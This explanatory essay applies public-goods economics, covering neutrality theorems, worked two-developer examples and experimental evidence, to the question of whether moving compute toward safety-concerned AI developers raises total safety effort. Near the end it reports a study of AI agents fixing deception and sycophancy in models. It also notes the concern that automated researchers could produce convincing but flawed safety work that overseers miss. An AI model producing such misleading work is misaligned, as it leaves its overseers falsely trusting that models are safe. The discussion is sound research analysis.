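# Does Shifting Compute and Market Share Toward Safety-Concerned AI Developers Make AI Safer?

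## What does it mean to shift resources toward safety-concerned developers?

A frontier developer is a company that builds AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Few companies do this because each new generation of models takes an enormous amount of computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), the working notes of a research group that measures the industry, covers the five largest: OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI.

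Some people who worry that AI could cause a catastrophe, meaning a disaster that harms everyone whichever company caused it, argue that buyers, investors, suppliers and governments should favour the more careful developers. They reason that if a handful of companies are going to build the technology, it matters which of them have the most computing power, money and customers.

A safety-concerned developer, in this argument, is one that would give up more profit or speed than its rivals would to lower the risk of catastrophe. Outsiders cannot observe this preference and have to infer it from spending and conduct. Neither a company's account of itself nor its legal form is enough to establish that preference. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed ahead of a stock market listing, the company is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance stockholders'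 financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and its stated purpose of responsibly developing advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. That duty lets them sacrifice profit but does not specify how much, so a board could arguably meet it with either a large safety budget or a modest one.

### What a developer does with its compute

Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models. Developers use it mainly for inference, capability research and safety effort. Inference means running finished models to answer customers' requests. Capability research consists of the experiments and training runs that make the next model stronger. Safety effort, which also takes money and staff, aims to make catastrophe less likely. It typically includes testing models for dangerous abilities, studying their inner workings and building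 safeguards against misuse.

Company accounts tend to show two of these uses rather than three, since capability research and safety effort both fall under research and development (R&D). At Anthropic, customers' money pays for more R&D than service. The company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of it went to R&D and less than a third to serving customers. For 2025, press figures that Epoch AI compiled put the company's spending at $4.1 billion on training models and $2.7 billion on serving them, so serving accounted for about two-fifths of the total.

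It is harder to see how much of that research is safety work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a developer's compute allocation as one of its three metrics. Anthropic estimated that safety took about 6% of its R&D compute in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If that week was typical and R&D used about two-thirds of all compute, then about 4% of the company's compute went to safety. This is thin evidence because it covers one week at one company, relies on that company's definition of safety, and leaves out salaries. A developer's safety share is the fraction of its resources that goes to safety effort. Measured by compute, that share can be small even at a company that presents itself as unusually careful.

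Capability research and safety work are also hard to separate. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, made models both better behaved and easier to sell. Safety researchers have argued for years over whether it counted as safety research. Anthropic holds that it did.

### How market share turns into compute

OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use. They rent them from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, so they turn money into compute by signing contracts. Revenue pays the rent, and when it grows fast, investors will pay for more. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes this happening at Anthropic, whose annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and which signed several large compute deals in April.

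Anthropic's listing documents show that its revenue and compute spending rose together in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports revenue of $11.6 billion and compute spending of $5.6 billion in the second quarter. Subtracting these from the half-year totals gives about $4.7 billion of revenue and $3.3 billion of compute spending in the first quarter. The company has also signed infrastructure contracts worth $630 billion, and it cannot cancel about 70% of them by value. Sales in one year therefore support commitments that determine how much compute the company will have for years.

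The link is looser for the other three developers, whose parent companies allot them compute. Google can fund DeepMind from advertising regardless of its AI models' market share, so a customer who stops paying for those models does not obviously reduce DeepMind's compute. Shifts in market share and compute are thus related but separate, and anyone who argues that one leads to the other has to specify for which companies it does.

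### Why safety effort is partly a public good

A public good, such as street lighting, benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it, and one person's use does not leave less for others. Suppose four households share a dark lane, and a lamp costs $100. The first lamp is worth $150 to each household, the second $80, the third $50 and the fourth $20. One household will buy the first lamp, since it is worth more to them than the $100 it costs. Nobody will buy a second, because the buyer would pay $100 for a benefit of $80. But the second lamp would be worth $320 to the four households together, the third $200 and the fourth only $80, so the households would be best off as a group with three lamps rather than one.

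The three households that enjoy the light without paying are free-riding. The outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no one can do better by changing only their own choice. The household with the lamp would lose by taking it down, and the others would lose by adding another. Everyone can see that three lamps would be better, but no household will add one as long as each decides alone.

If one of the four households values light 50% more than its neighbours do, a second lamp is worth $120 to it and a third $75. This household buys two lamps, and the other three buy none. The lane is better lit than before because one household cares more about light, and that household pays for both lamps.

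Safety effort resembles the lamps in two respects. A developer that makes a catastrophe less likely also protects its rivals, their customers and people who have never used AI, and it cannot charge them for this. The knowledge it produces also spreads. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, counts on this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he explains that other companies can adopt technical safety innovations once they are published. Anthropic has applied a different rule to capability research. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the founding statement of its strategy, the company said that it generally does not publish this work because it does not want to speed up progress in the field.

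The resemblance is only partial, because the developer that pays for safety work keeps some of the benefit. A model that reliably does what its users ask sells better, and a developer that prevents its own accidents avoids lawsuits. Anthropic described many of its safety techniques as economically valuable. Even a company with no concern for the outside world would therefore do some safety work, up to the point where more of it would be unprofitable. The free-riding problem concerns the safety work beyond that point. Some safety work also reduces the risk from only one developer's models. If a safeguard stops Claude from helping with a cyberattack, a rival's model that lacks one could still help.

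### The argument for cautious leadership

Anthropic has argued publicly since 2023 that careful companies should be at the frontier. The current short version of the argument appears in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values the company trains its models to have. The document calls the company's position "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others. It adds that commercial success pays for research on frontier models and gives the company more influence over policy and industry norms.

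The bet depends heavily on the word "regardless." It compares two worlds that both contain powerful AI, so the only question is who should build it. People who believe that laws or widespread refusal could stop the technology, or delay it for decades, are comparing different worlds, and the argument gives them little reason to change their minds.

In 2023, Anthropic gave four reasons for a company worried about dangerous models to build them rather than study other people's. The most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models, including "debate", in which AI systems argue opposing sides so that a judge can assess the answer. Researchers need to know how safety methods change as models grow. And if large models do prove very dangerous, convincing evidence of the danger will probably have to come from large models. Anthropic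 also thought it important to have an organisation that could quickly put new safety research into real products.

These are reasons for working close to the frontier, but they do not show that a careful company should be in front or that its share of the world's compute should grow. The 2023 statement is cautious on this point. It says that Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude by the spring of 2022, used it for safety research instead of releasing it, and began to deploy it once the gap between Claude and the public state of the art had narrowed. The case for leading later relied more on influence. By November 2026, Amodei was arguing that a company can do more to move the rest of the industry toward better practice when it is ahead.

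As a claim about moving resources, the argument for cautious leadership needs four premises:

1. Safety-concerned developers spend a larger part of each additional unit of resources on safety than the developers who would otherwise have received it.
2. The resources they gain come from those less concerned developers.
3. Any speeding up of the race toward more powerful AI does not cancel the gain.
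4. Less concerned developers do not respond by becoming more reckless.

If all four hold, the shift lowers the risk of catastrophe. This is a reconstruction of the argument, and a proponent need not accept all of it. Amodei, for example, rejects the idea that the aim is to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI. He emphasizes setting an example that rivals come under pressure to follow.

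The first premise is about how a developer would use additional resources, which may differ from how it has used its resources on average. A company that has used 6% of its research compute for safety might spend 10% of its next billion dollars on safety, or none of it.

The second is often doubtful. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A growing developer can therefore draw on chips that would otherwise have run recommendation systems or smaller companies' models. Even a direct transfer may weaken the competitor less than it seems to. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis belonging to its competitor xAI (now SpaceXAI), along with part of a second site, for up to $15 billion a year. xAI gave up the use of that compute in exchange for the money, and was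 planning a major expansion of the second site.

Proponents acknowledge a risk in the third premise. Being ahead "also accelerates the field", in Amodei's words, and the 2023 statement warned that research done for safety could hasten the arrival of dangerous technology. Critics think this concedes too little. In *Anthropic*, a published note on the statement, Matuschak objected that it doesn't discuss incentives, although the founders, funders and staff of such a company would all have strong incentives to accelerate. On this view, a promise to resist those incentives needs a long justification of its own. Matuschak also found no account of how other developers would react or why they would pay attention to published safety work, a gap that bears on the fourth premise. Anthropic's later writing on a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be seen as responsible, does offer such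 an account.

### Two things that "more safety" can mean

People who say that shifting resources would make AI safer may mean that it would increase total safety effort or that it would reduce catastrophe risk. Total safety effort is the sum of what all developers spend on making catastrophe less likely, which could in principle be measured. Catastrophe risk is the probability that a catastrophe happens. Nobody can measure it directly, and it depends on much besides spending. If a shift increases the world's safety effort by a tenth but brings the most dangerous models forward by two years, catastrophe risk may be no lower than before.

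Suppose, using invented figures, that a concerned developer puts 6 of its next 100 units of compute into safety and a less concerned one puts in 2. Moving 100 units from the less concerned developer to the concerned one adds 4 units of safety effort and removes 4 from everything else. If the second premise fails, and the concerned developer's 100 units are newly built chips that take nothing from anyone, safety effort rises by 6. The other 94 units go to serving customers and to capability research, so the world also has more of both. New resources therefore add more to total safety effort than transferred ones, but they could well be worse for catastrophe risk.

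Risk would also fall without any new research if every developer applied the safety methods that already exist. One goal in Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) is for AI safety to become "a universal practice backstopped by law", which no single company could achieve through its own spending. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who heads a company that says it has always devoted a substantial fraction of its efforts to risk, concluded that investment in prevention was no longer enough unless capability research also slowed.

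If every other developer kept spending the same amount on safety, the first premise would be enough to show that the shift increases total safety effort. But once one household on the lane was ready to pay for two lamps, its neighbours had no reason to buy any. A similar response among developers would, under certain conditions, cancel the effect of the shift entirely.

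## Why might the shift change nothing?

On the lane, one household's extra lamp displaced its neighbours' lamps. Economists have worked out when such displacement fully offsets the addition. In their model, people each divide a budget between a public good and private goods, which only the buyer enjoys. Warr (1983) proved in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution of Income* that if everyone affected already pays for some of the public good, moving income from one person to another doesn't change the total amount of it. Economists call this result neutrality.

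Earlier writers had assumed instead that a government could get more of a public good by shifting income toward people who would give more of an extra dollar to it. The case for shifting money and compute toward safety-concerned developers has the same form, with companies in place of citizens.

Warr's proof used calculus and applied most directly to small transfers. Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian generalised it in *On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (1986). They showed that the model has only one equilibrium, so a transfer cannot move the group to some other outcome. Large transfers are also neutral, provided that they pass between contributors (those who provide some of the public good in equilibrium) and that nobody loses more than they were giving.

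### Two developers with 200 units between them

Suppose there are two developers, A and B, and A is more concerned about catastrophe. Each divides its budget between safety effort and its own capability research and products. Let x be a developer's spending on its own capability research and products, and let G be the two developers' combined safety effort. A's utility, a number that ranks outcomes from worse to better for A, is 0.5 ln x + 0.5 ln G. B's is 0.75 ln x + 0.25 ln G. A weights x and G equally, while B gives x three times as much weight as G. The natural logarithm, ln, means that each further unit of x or G adds less utility than the one before.

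With a budget of 70, A spends 30 on safety and 40 on capability. With a budget of 130, B spends 10 on safety and 120 on capability. Neither can gain by changing only its own split, because one more unit is worth the same to each developer in safety as in capability. For A, that value is 0.5/40 in both cases. For B, a unit of capability is worth 0.75/120 and a unit of safety is worth 0.25/40, both of which equal 0.00625.

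Now take 5 units from B and hand them to A. In the new equilibrium A gives 35, B gives 5, and the total is still 40. Other divisions of the 200 units give the same total:

| A's budget | B's budget | A's safety effort | B's safety effort | Total safety effort | A's own spending | B's own spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 150 | 10 | 30 | 40 | 40 | 120 |
| 70 | 130 | 30 | 10 | 40 | 40 | 120 |
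| 75 | 125 | 35 | 5 | 40 | 40 | 120 |
| 80 | 120 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 120 |

Spending on capability and products also stays the same, so the transfer neither slows B down nor helps A catch up.

The first row shows why it is hard to infer a developer's concern for safety from its spending. With budgets of 50 and 150, A and B each spend exactly 20% of their budgets on safety, although A cares far more about it. B also pays for three-quarters of the total safety spending, but only because it has most of the money.

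*On the Private Provision of Public Goods: A Diagrammatic Exposition* (Ley, 1996) shows that, with two people, a transfer leaves the total unchanged as long as it takes no more from a person than that person was giving. Starting from 70 and 130, up to 10 can be transferred from B or up to 30 from A. Past those limits, one developer has stopped giving and the total begins to change.

### Why B cuts exactly what A adds

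If the other developer's giving stayed fixed, A would put half of each extra unit into safety, and B would cut its safety giving by a quarter of each unit it lost. On those figures, moving 5 units from B to A adds 2.5 to safety and removes 1.25, so the total should rise to 41.25. The first premise of the argument for cautious leadership, that the concerned developer spends more of each additional unit on safety, rests on this reasoning.

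The calculation leaves out how the developers respond to each other. Suppose they take turns. A, with its larger budget, raises its safety effort from 30 to 32.5. B now has less money and more protection from A's work, so it cuts its effort from 10 to about 6.9. A makes up part of the shortfall by going to 34.1, and B cuts again to 5.7. The adjustments get smaller, and A settles at 35 and B at 5. The theorem applies only to this end point. Real developers might reach it by another route, or adjust more slowly than budgets change.

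The resting point is exactly there because the transfer leaves B's "full income" unchanged. *Aggregative Public Good Games* (Cornes and Hartley, 2003) uses that term for a person's own budget plus everything that others give to the public good. A's safety effort counts toward B's full income because B benefits from it just as if B had paid for it. B's full income was 130 + 30 = 160 before the transfer and is 125 + 35 = 160 afterwards. B can still have what it chose before, 120 for itself and a total of 40 for safety, by spending 5 on safety instead of 10. The only options it has lost are those where it spends more than 125 on itself, which it did not want when it could afford them.

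A's full income also stays at 80 (70 + 10 before the shift, 75 + 5 after). A can now spend up to 75 on capability, but it could already have spent up to 70 and it stopped at 40. Given preferences of this ordinary shape, A won't find spending more than 70 attractive when it had already rejected going above 40.

B makes this cut because A is now paying for more of what B has always wanted, not because B is retaliating or has changed its goals.

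### The derivation

The same reasoning works for any number of developers. Developer i has a budget mᵢ, spends xᵢ on itself and gives gᵢ to safety, so xᵢ + gᵢ = mᵢ. Total safety effort G is the sum of all the gᵢ, and M is the sum of all the budgets. Warr allowed for many private goods with different prices, but one private good, with every price set at 1, is enough to show how the proof works.

Start with one developer's choice. Moving a unit from its own spending to safety costs it the marginal utility of x, meaning the value of the last unit of x, and gains it the marginal utility of G. If the first were larger, the developer would give less, and if the second were larger, it would give more. A developer that gives something therefore sits where the two are equal:

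marginal utility of xᵢ = marginal utility of G

This is the first-order condition. For A it reads 0.5/x = 0.5/G, so A's own spending equals G. For B it reads 0.75/x = 0.25/G, so B's own spending equals 3G. In general, the condition can be solved for own spending as a function of total safety effort:

xᵢ = fᵢ(G)

This function does not include the developer's budget, so the amount a contributor keeps for itself depends only on G. The contributor spends the rest of its budget on safety.

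Now put this into each budget, which gives mᵢ − gᵢ = fᵢ(G), and add up the budgets of all the contributors:

M − G = f₁(G) + f₂(G) + … + fₙ(G)

The individual budgets have dropped out, leaving only their sum. As G rises, the left side falls. The right side rises, because a developer that wants more safety also wants more for itself. So the two sides can be equal at only one value of G, which depends only on M. In the example, 200 − G = G + 3G, so G = 40.

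A transfer does not change M, so it does not change G or any developer's own spending, fᵢ(G). Any change in a developer's budget must therefore be matched by an equal change in its safety effort.

This still holds when the developers have different preferences. Preferences determine the shape of each fᵢ, and so affect the size of G, but the equation adds the functions together without tying any of them to a developer's budget. Moving money between A and B within the neutral range therefore leaves total safety effort at 40. If B came to share A's preferences, the equation would become 200 − G = G + G, and total safety effort would rise to about 67.

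Neutrality leaves total safety effort at 40, which is less than would be efficient. Warr pointed out that equilibrium provision falls short in this way, as it did on the lane. If A and B each gave 3 units more, the total would be 46 and both would be better off by their own standards, but moving money between them does not bring about that increase.

### What the proof assumes

The result needs a fairly long list of conditions. Translated from consumers to developers, they are:

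1. Safety effort is a single public good, and its total is the plain sum of what each developer gives. A unit from A protects the world exactly as well as a unit from B. Warr noted that his analysis does not extend directly to two or more separate public goods.
2. Every contributor pays the same price for a unit of safety effort.
3. A developer values only its own spending and the total. It gains nothing extra from having done the safety work itself, such as a better reputation or fewer lawsuits.
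4. Budgets come from outside the model. Spending on capability does not enlarge a developer's later budget, and a transfer wastes nothing on the way.
5. Each developer decides alone and takes the others' giving as fixed. There are no agreements, threats or attempts to lead by example.
6. Developers know one another's budgets. According to *Private Information in the BBV Model of Public Goods*, redistribution can raise or lower the total when incomes are uncertain and private, even if the set of contributors stays the same.
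7. No developer considers how its giving affects the prices of other things. *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good* identifies this as a condition on which neutrality crucially depends.
8. Preferences are well behaved. Developers like more of both goods and prefer mixtures to extremes, and a richer developer would want more of each. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2019), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, explained that the requirement about richer developers guarantees a unique equilibrium, and that neutrality can hold without it.
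9. Every developer that gains or loses by the transfer is a contributor both before and after it.

Bernheim (1986) found that the third condition had "untenable implications" and called for a fresh look at why people give. The condition also fits AI developers badly, since they keep some of the benefit of their own safety work. The fourth condition is about as doubtful, because some developers use product revenue to pay for later compute.

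But a theorem's conclusion can roughly hold when its assumptions are only roughly true. We need evidence to tell whether people offset one another's gifts in practice, and the available evidence is about students and radio listeners, not AI companies.

### Tests in the laboratory

The most direct test changed people's endowments partway through a game and recorded how the same people responded. In *Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision*, Maurice, Rouaix and Willinger (2009) recruited 128 students in Montpellier and put them in fixed groups of four. In each round, every student divided tokens between a private account, where each further token earned less than the last, and a public account, where each token gave 15 points to all four members. A student who cared only about their own points did best by putting 13 tokens in the private account and the rest in the public one.

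Each group of four had 80 tokens per round, divided either equally, with 20 for each member, or unequally, with 15 for two members and 25 for the other two. The theory predicts that a student with 15 tokens will give 2, one with 20 will give 7 and one with 25 will give 12, so the group should give 28 in total under either division.

The students played ten rounds and then learned that they would play ten more. At that point, endowments changed from equal to unequal in eight groups and from unequal to equal in another eight. Sixteen other groups, eight with equal endowments and eight with unequal ones, kept what they had, so the researchers could separate the effect of redistribution from the effect of restarting the game.

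The group-level results fit neutrality. The average gift per member went from 10.1 to 9.1 tokens where endowments became unequal and from 8.7 to 8.2 where they became equal. Neither change was statistically significant, and giving also fell slightly in the groups whose endowments stayed the same. However, there were only eight groups per condition and giving varied widely between them, so a moderate effect could have gone undetected.

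Individuals followed the theory less closely. Each should have adjusted by 5 tokens, the full amount gained or lost:

| Average change in a student's gift | Predicted | Equal to unequal | Unequal to equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who gained 5 tokens | +5 | +2.53 | +2.68 |
| Students who lost 5 tokens | −5 | −4.53 | −3.71 |

The students who gained passed on about half of their gain, and those who lost cut their contributions to the public account by most of their loss. Group totals held roughly steady because the gainers gave less than the theory predicts and the losers gave more. If A and B behaved like these students, A would keep half of its gain for capability research while B cut its safety effort by nearly the full amount of its loss, and the transfer would slightly reduce total safety effort. These figures are weak evidence for that conclusion, since part of the fall reflects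 the general decline in giving. In the 2013 journal version, the researchers reported that the difference between gainers and losers was not significant.

The design also gave students no financial reason to give less when others gave more, because keeping 13 tokens was the best choice whatever the other members did. Among developers, B's response to A depends on having such a reason. The students instead gave slightly more after rounds in which their group had been generous.

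An earlier experiment did include this step. In *The Voluntary Provision of Public Goods under Varying Income Distributions*, Chan, Mestelman and colleagues (1996) set payoffs for groups of three so that a student's best response to each extra token from the others was to give half a token less. Group behaviour again matched the model, but individual behaviour did not. Students with low endowments gave more than predicted, and those with high endowments gave less. A later handbook chapter by Chan, Mestelman and Muller reported the same pattern, with group totals supporting neutrality when endowments moved among contributors. But the 1996 experiment compared separate groups that had different endowments from the start, so no student gained or lost income. The Montpellier study did redistribute income but gave participants no reason to react to others, so neither study tested both together.

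### A test on public radio

Brunner (1997), in *An Empirical Test of Neutrality and the Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, tested for neutrality in real donations to public radio, which suits the test well because it is a public good and each station serves only its own area. For 183 American localities, Brunner matched listeners' 1986 donations with incomes from the 1990 census. If neutrality held across whole populations, localities with the same average income should give about the same amount, however unequally that income was divided. If many residents gave nothing, the more unequal localities should give more, because donors there would have more of the income.

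Brunner used six measures of inequality, each most sensitive to a different part of the income range, and controlled for population, education, age, tax rates and government support. More unequal places gave more by all six measures, and the relationship was statistically significant for five, so Brunner rejected neutrality.

The exception was the measure that responds most to differences among the very rich. A survey had put the average donor in the top quarter of incomes, so income that moves among the very rich probably moves from one donor to another. Brunner took the lack of a relationship on this measure as support for neutrality among contributors, but the support is fairly weak. Going by the published estimates, a typical difference between localities on this measure was associated with about 10% more in donations, compared with about 20% on a measure that gives more weight to middle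 incomes. The 10% estimate is not close to zero, and it is too imprecise to distinguish from either zero or the 20% one. The study also compared different places, which may differ in other ways that affect giving, rather than observing what happened when income moved.

Brunner's figures on government grants bear on the same theorem, under which contributors who are taxed to fund a grant should cut their donations by the same amount. In the radio data, an extra dollar of government support was associated with only 7.5 cents less in private donations, though Brunner warned that matching grants might hide some of the effect. He contrasted this with a laboratory experiment by James Andreoni, in which every player was a contributor and the offset was 71.5%. Displacement appears to be substantial but incomplete among people who all give, and slight in a population where most give nothing.

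If all AI developers contribute to safety, they are more like Andreoni's players than like a city of radio listeners. They are few, they watch one another closely, and each is large enough for its safety work to matter to the rest. But a company cannot see its rivals' safety budgets the way Andreoni's students could see the group's gifts after each round. It might take years to notice that a rival was doing more, and longer to cut its own safety teams.

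### What this means for someone funding the more worried developer

Suppose that a funder persuades some of B's customers to move to A, and that 5 units of budget go with them. A year later, A's safety effort has risen by 5, the full amount it gained, but B's has fallen by 5, so total safety effort is still 40. If the funder published only A's increase, the figure would be accurate and the shift would look like a great success. Readers couldn't tell whether the shift had worked without seeing B's figures too.

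Adding new money raises safety effort only slightly more than shifting existing money does. If the funder gives A 10 units from outside, the combined budget rises from 200 to 210 and total safety effort from 40 to 42. A spends 8 of the 10 units on safety, but B cuts its own safety effort from 10 to 4 and spends the 6 units it saves on capability and products, so most of the gift to A ends up funding B's other work.

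Giving the same 10 units to B would also have raised the total to 42. Faias and colleagues noted that, in the model, contributors are indifferent to which of them receives any extra income. A would therefore not mind if the money went to B, an odd conclusion that depends heavily on the model's assumptions.

Requiring A to spend the grant on safety would not change the result. A already planned to spend more than 10 units on safety, so it can use the grant for that work and move its own money elsewhere. The requirement would matter only if the grant were larger than what A would otherwise have spent on safety.

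The yield also falls as the number of contributors grows. Cornes and Hartley worked out the case in which every contributor, taking the others' giving as fixed, would put half of an extra unit of money into the public good. With n contributors, a new unit raises total contributions by 1/(n + 1), which is a sixth of a unit for five developers and an eleventh for ten.

These figures all depend on B having safety work that it is willing to cut. B would continue any safety work that pays for itself, whatever A did. A funder deciding between developers would therefore need to know how much the less concerned ones spend on safety beyond what is profitable. If they spend only what is profitable, they won't cut back when A does more.

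## When does the shift raise total safety effort?

In the example, B has no safety work left to cut once 10 of its 130 units have moved to A, so moving more is no longer neutral.

### When one developer gives nothing

At budgets of 80 and 120, B spends everything on its own capability research and products. If B loses another unit, it must cut that spending because it has no safety effort to cut. A is now the only contributor and puts half of its budget into safety, so each further unit that moves from B to A raises total safety effort by half a unit. *On the private provision of public goods* covers both this case and the neutral one.

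| A's budget | B's budget | A's safety effort | B's safety effort | Total safety effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 180 | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| 40 | 160 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 70 | 130 | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| 80 | 120 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 120 | 80 | 60 | 0 | 60 |

With only 20 units, A spends nothing on safety, although it cares more about catastrophe than B does. B already provides 45 units of safety, so another unit of safety is worth only 0.5/45, or about 0.011, to A, while another unit of capability is worth 0.5/20, or 0.025. Only B spends on safety here, as only A does in the last two rows, and total safety effort again exceeds 40.

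Concentrating resources in either developer can therefore raise total safety effort, because a sole contributor cannot rely on anyone else's effort. This can happen even when developers are equally concerned about safety. Two developers with A's preferences and 200 units between them would contribute about 67 in total, whereas one such developer with all 200 would contribute 100.

Moving money to a small, careful company can therefore lower total safety effort. Suppose A, the more concerned developer, starts with 20 units and a funder steadily moves money to it from B. Total safety effort falls from 45 to 40 as A grows to 40 units, stays at 40 until A has 80, and returns to 45 only when A has 90, nearly half of all units.

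How well AI developers fit this case depends on how many of them do safety work beyond what is profitable. Andreoni has argued that, in the standard model, the fraction of people who contribute shrinks to zero as an economy grows. That prediction doesn't fit public radio, which many people donate to. But there are only five frontier developers, so the model allows several of them to contribute.

It is easier to judge whether real shifts are large enough to matter. In the example, the total stays flat while A's budget rises from 40 to 80, a neutral range equal to a fifth of the combined budget of 200. Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. Changes that large could well move a developer out of the neutral range, whichever end it started from.

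The effect also depends on where the money comes from. Faias and colleagues showed that in the basic model, a transfer between two non-contributors leaves the total unchanged as long as neither starts contributing. A campaign that moved customers from an indifferent developer to one that cared slightly more about safety would therefore not change total safety effort if the second developer still contributed nothing. Moving the same customers to a contributor would raise the total.

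Non-contributors might even gain from such a transfer. Suppose only one of five developers contributes to safety, and it would put half of any extra money into safety. If each of the other four gives it 1 unit of money, the contributor receives 4 and adds 2 units of safety effort. All four gain if a unit of safety is worth more than half a unit of their own money to them. None of them would pay alone, because a single payment of 1 unit buys only half a unit of safety. Cornes and Hartley derived the general condition, which becomes easier to meet as the number of non-contributors grows. Such a transfer would require an agreement or a levy, and the model includes neither.

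### When one developer's safety spending goes further

Warr's proof also requires a unit of money to buy the same protection wherever anyone spends it. Suppose instead that A's safety spending is 1.2 times as effective as B's, perhaps because A has better researchers, and measure total safety effort by what B's money would buy. A now compares one unit for itself with 1.2 units of safety, so it keeps G/1.2 for itself instead of G. B still keeps 3G. Adding up what is left for safety gives:

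5G = 1.2 × A's budget + B's budget

At budgets of 70 and 130, A spends 34.3 on safety and B spends 1.6. Total safety spending falls from 40 to 35.9, but G rises from 40 to 42.8. Measuring safety effort by total spending would therefore show a 10% decline even though protection rose 7%.

While both developers give, each further unit that moves from B to A adds only 0.2/5 = 0.04 to the total. That stage is short, though. B stops giving when A's budget reaches about 71.4, rather than 80 as it would if the two were equally effective. After that, each unit moved adds 0.6, compared with 0.5 if A were no more effective than B. Most of the practical effect of A's 20% advantage therefore comes from B stopping sooner.

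As long as effectiveness stays constant, moving money from a higher-cost contributor to a lower-cost one raises the total. Cornes and Hartley proved this, and Ley (1997), in *Public-Good Productivity Differentials and Non-Cooperative Public-Good Provision*, proved it for any number of contributors. Everyone gains, including the party that gives up the money. If A has 70 and B has 130, moving one unit from B to A raises B's spending on itself from 128.4 to 128.5, because B can cut its safety effort by more than it lost. An earlier version of this result, known as the Rotten Spouse Theorem, is that even a selfish spouse does better by handing money to the spouse who is better at producing what the household shares.

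Ley mentions a similar case in climate policy. A Dutch foundation pays for forests in Latin America, where absorbing a tonne of carbon costs less. The equivalent in AI would be a developer paying a more effective rival to do its safety research.

A developer can become more effective at safety work and end up worse off. *International public goods and contribution productivity differentials* (Ihori, 1996) found that a country that is highly productive in contributing to a shared good does not necessarily have high welfare. Similarly, A's advantage leads it to spend more on safety and lets B spend less, so A keeps 35.7 units for itself instead of 40. Despite the higher total, A is worse off by its own standards than when it was no better than B at safety work. A developer that foresaw this would have a reason not to become too good at safety work.

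If A shared its methods and B's safety spending also became 1.2 times as effective, the total would rise to 48, and both developers would be better off than when neither had the improvement. Starting from 42.8, a funder would have to move 10 units to A to reach the same total if A kept the methods to itself. Once both have the methods, transfers between them are neutral again. This reason for giving a careful developer more resources is therefore weaker when the developer is better at sharing what it knows.

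Diminishing returns can make the shift reduce total safety effort. Ley considered a recipient that becomes less effective once it expands beyond its current level. If the next unit of resources produces less safety effort at the recipient than it would have at the donor, the total falls, however effective the recipient was before. A company with an excellent record may already have hired the best available people and funded its best ideas, in which case its record would be a poor guide to what the next billion dollars would buy.

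### Do frontier models make safety research more productive?

A developer with very capable models may gain an advantage by using them to work on safety, and there is now fairly good evidence that this can succeed. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gave AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten measurable faults to fix in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users against the truth) and obeying disguised harmful requests.

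Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier results, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and saw its score on several benchmarks before trying again. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or use test data, and the researchers discarded any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

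For comparison, 28 people with experience in safety research each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their proposals covered seven of the ten faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score across several runs. The methods of six human researchers closed an average of 20%.

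Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favoured the agents. The people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which favours lucky scores. Cost does not explain the difference. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, so a full run of five cost up to $960 in model use, not counting the chips for training. A person paid $150 an hour for eight hours cost $1,200. The agents' main advantage was being able to try many things. Starting them from a human researcher's idea did not improve their results.

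The methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In another test, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours trying to fix all ten faults at once in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. The agent closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full safety training.

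None of this shows that a safety-concerned developer gets more from its safety spending than a less concerned one. Most of the work needed no privileged access. The agents ran on a model that anyone can rent and trained models that anyone can download, and Anthropic has published the software so that others can use it on their own models. Only the test on the early version of Opus 4.8 required an unfinished frontier model, and every frontier developer has those. Such access is a reason to fund safety work at a frontier developer rather than at a university or charity, but it gives no reason to choose one frontier developer over another. The 1.2 in the example is invented, and the study provides no real figure to replace it.

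The results also cover only faults that a benchmark can measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that much safety research consists of tasks whose results are hard to check. On such tasks, automated researchers could produce convincing work with serious errors that neither people nor other agents would notice. The developer would then wrongly believe that its next model was safe.

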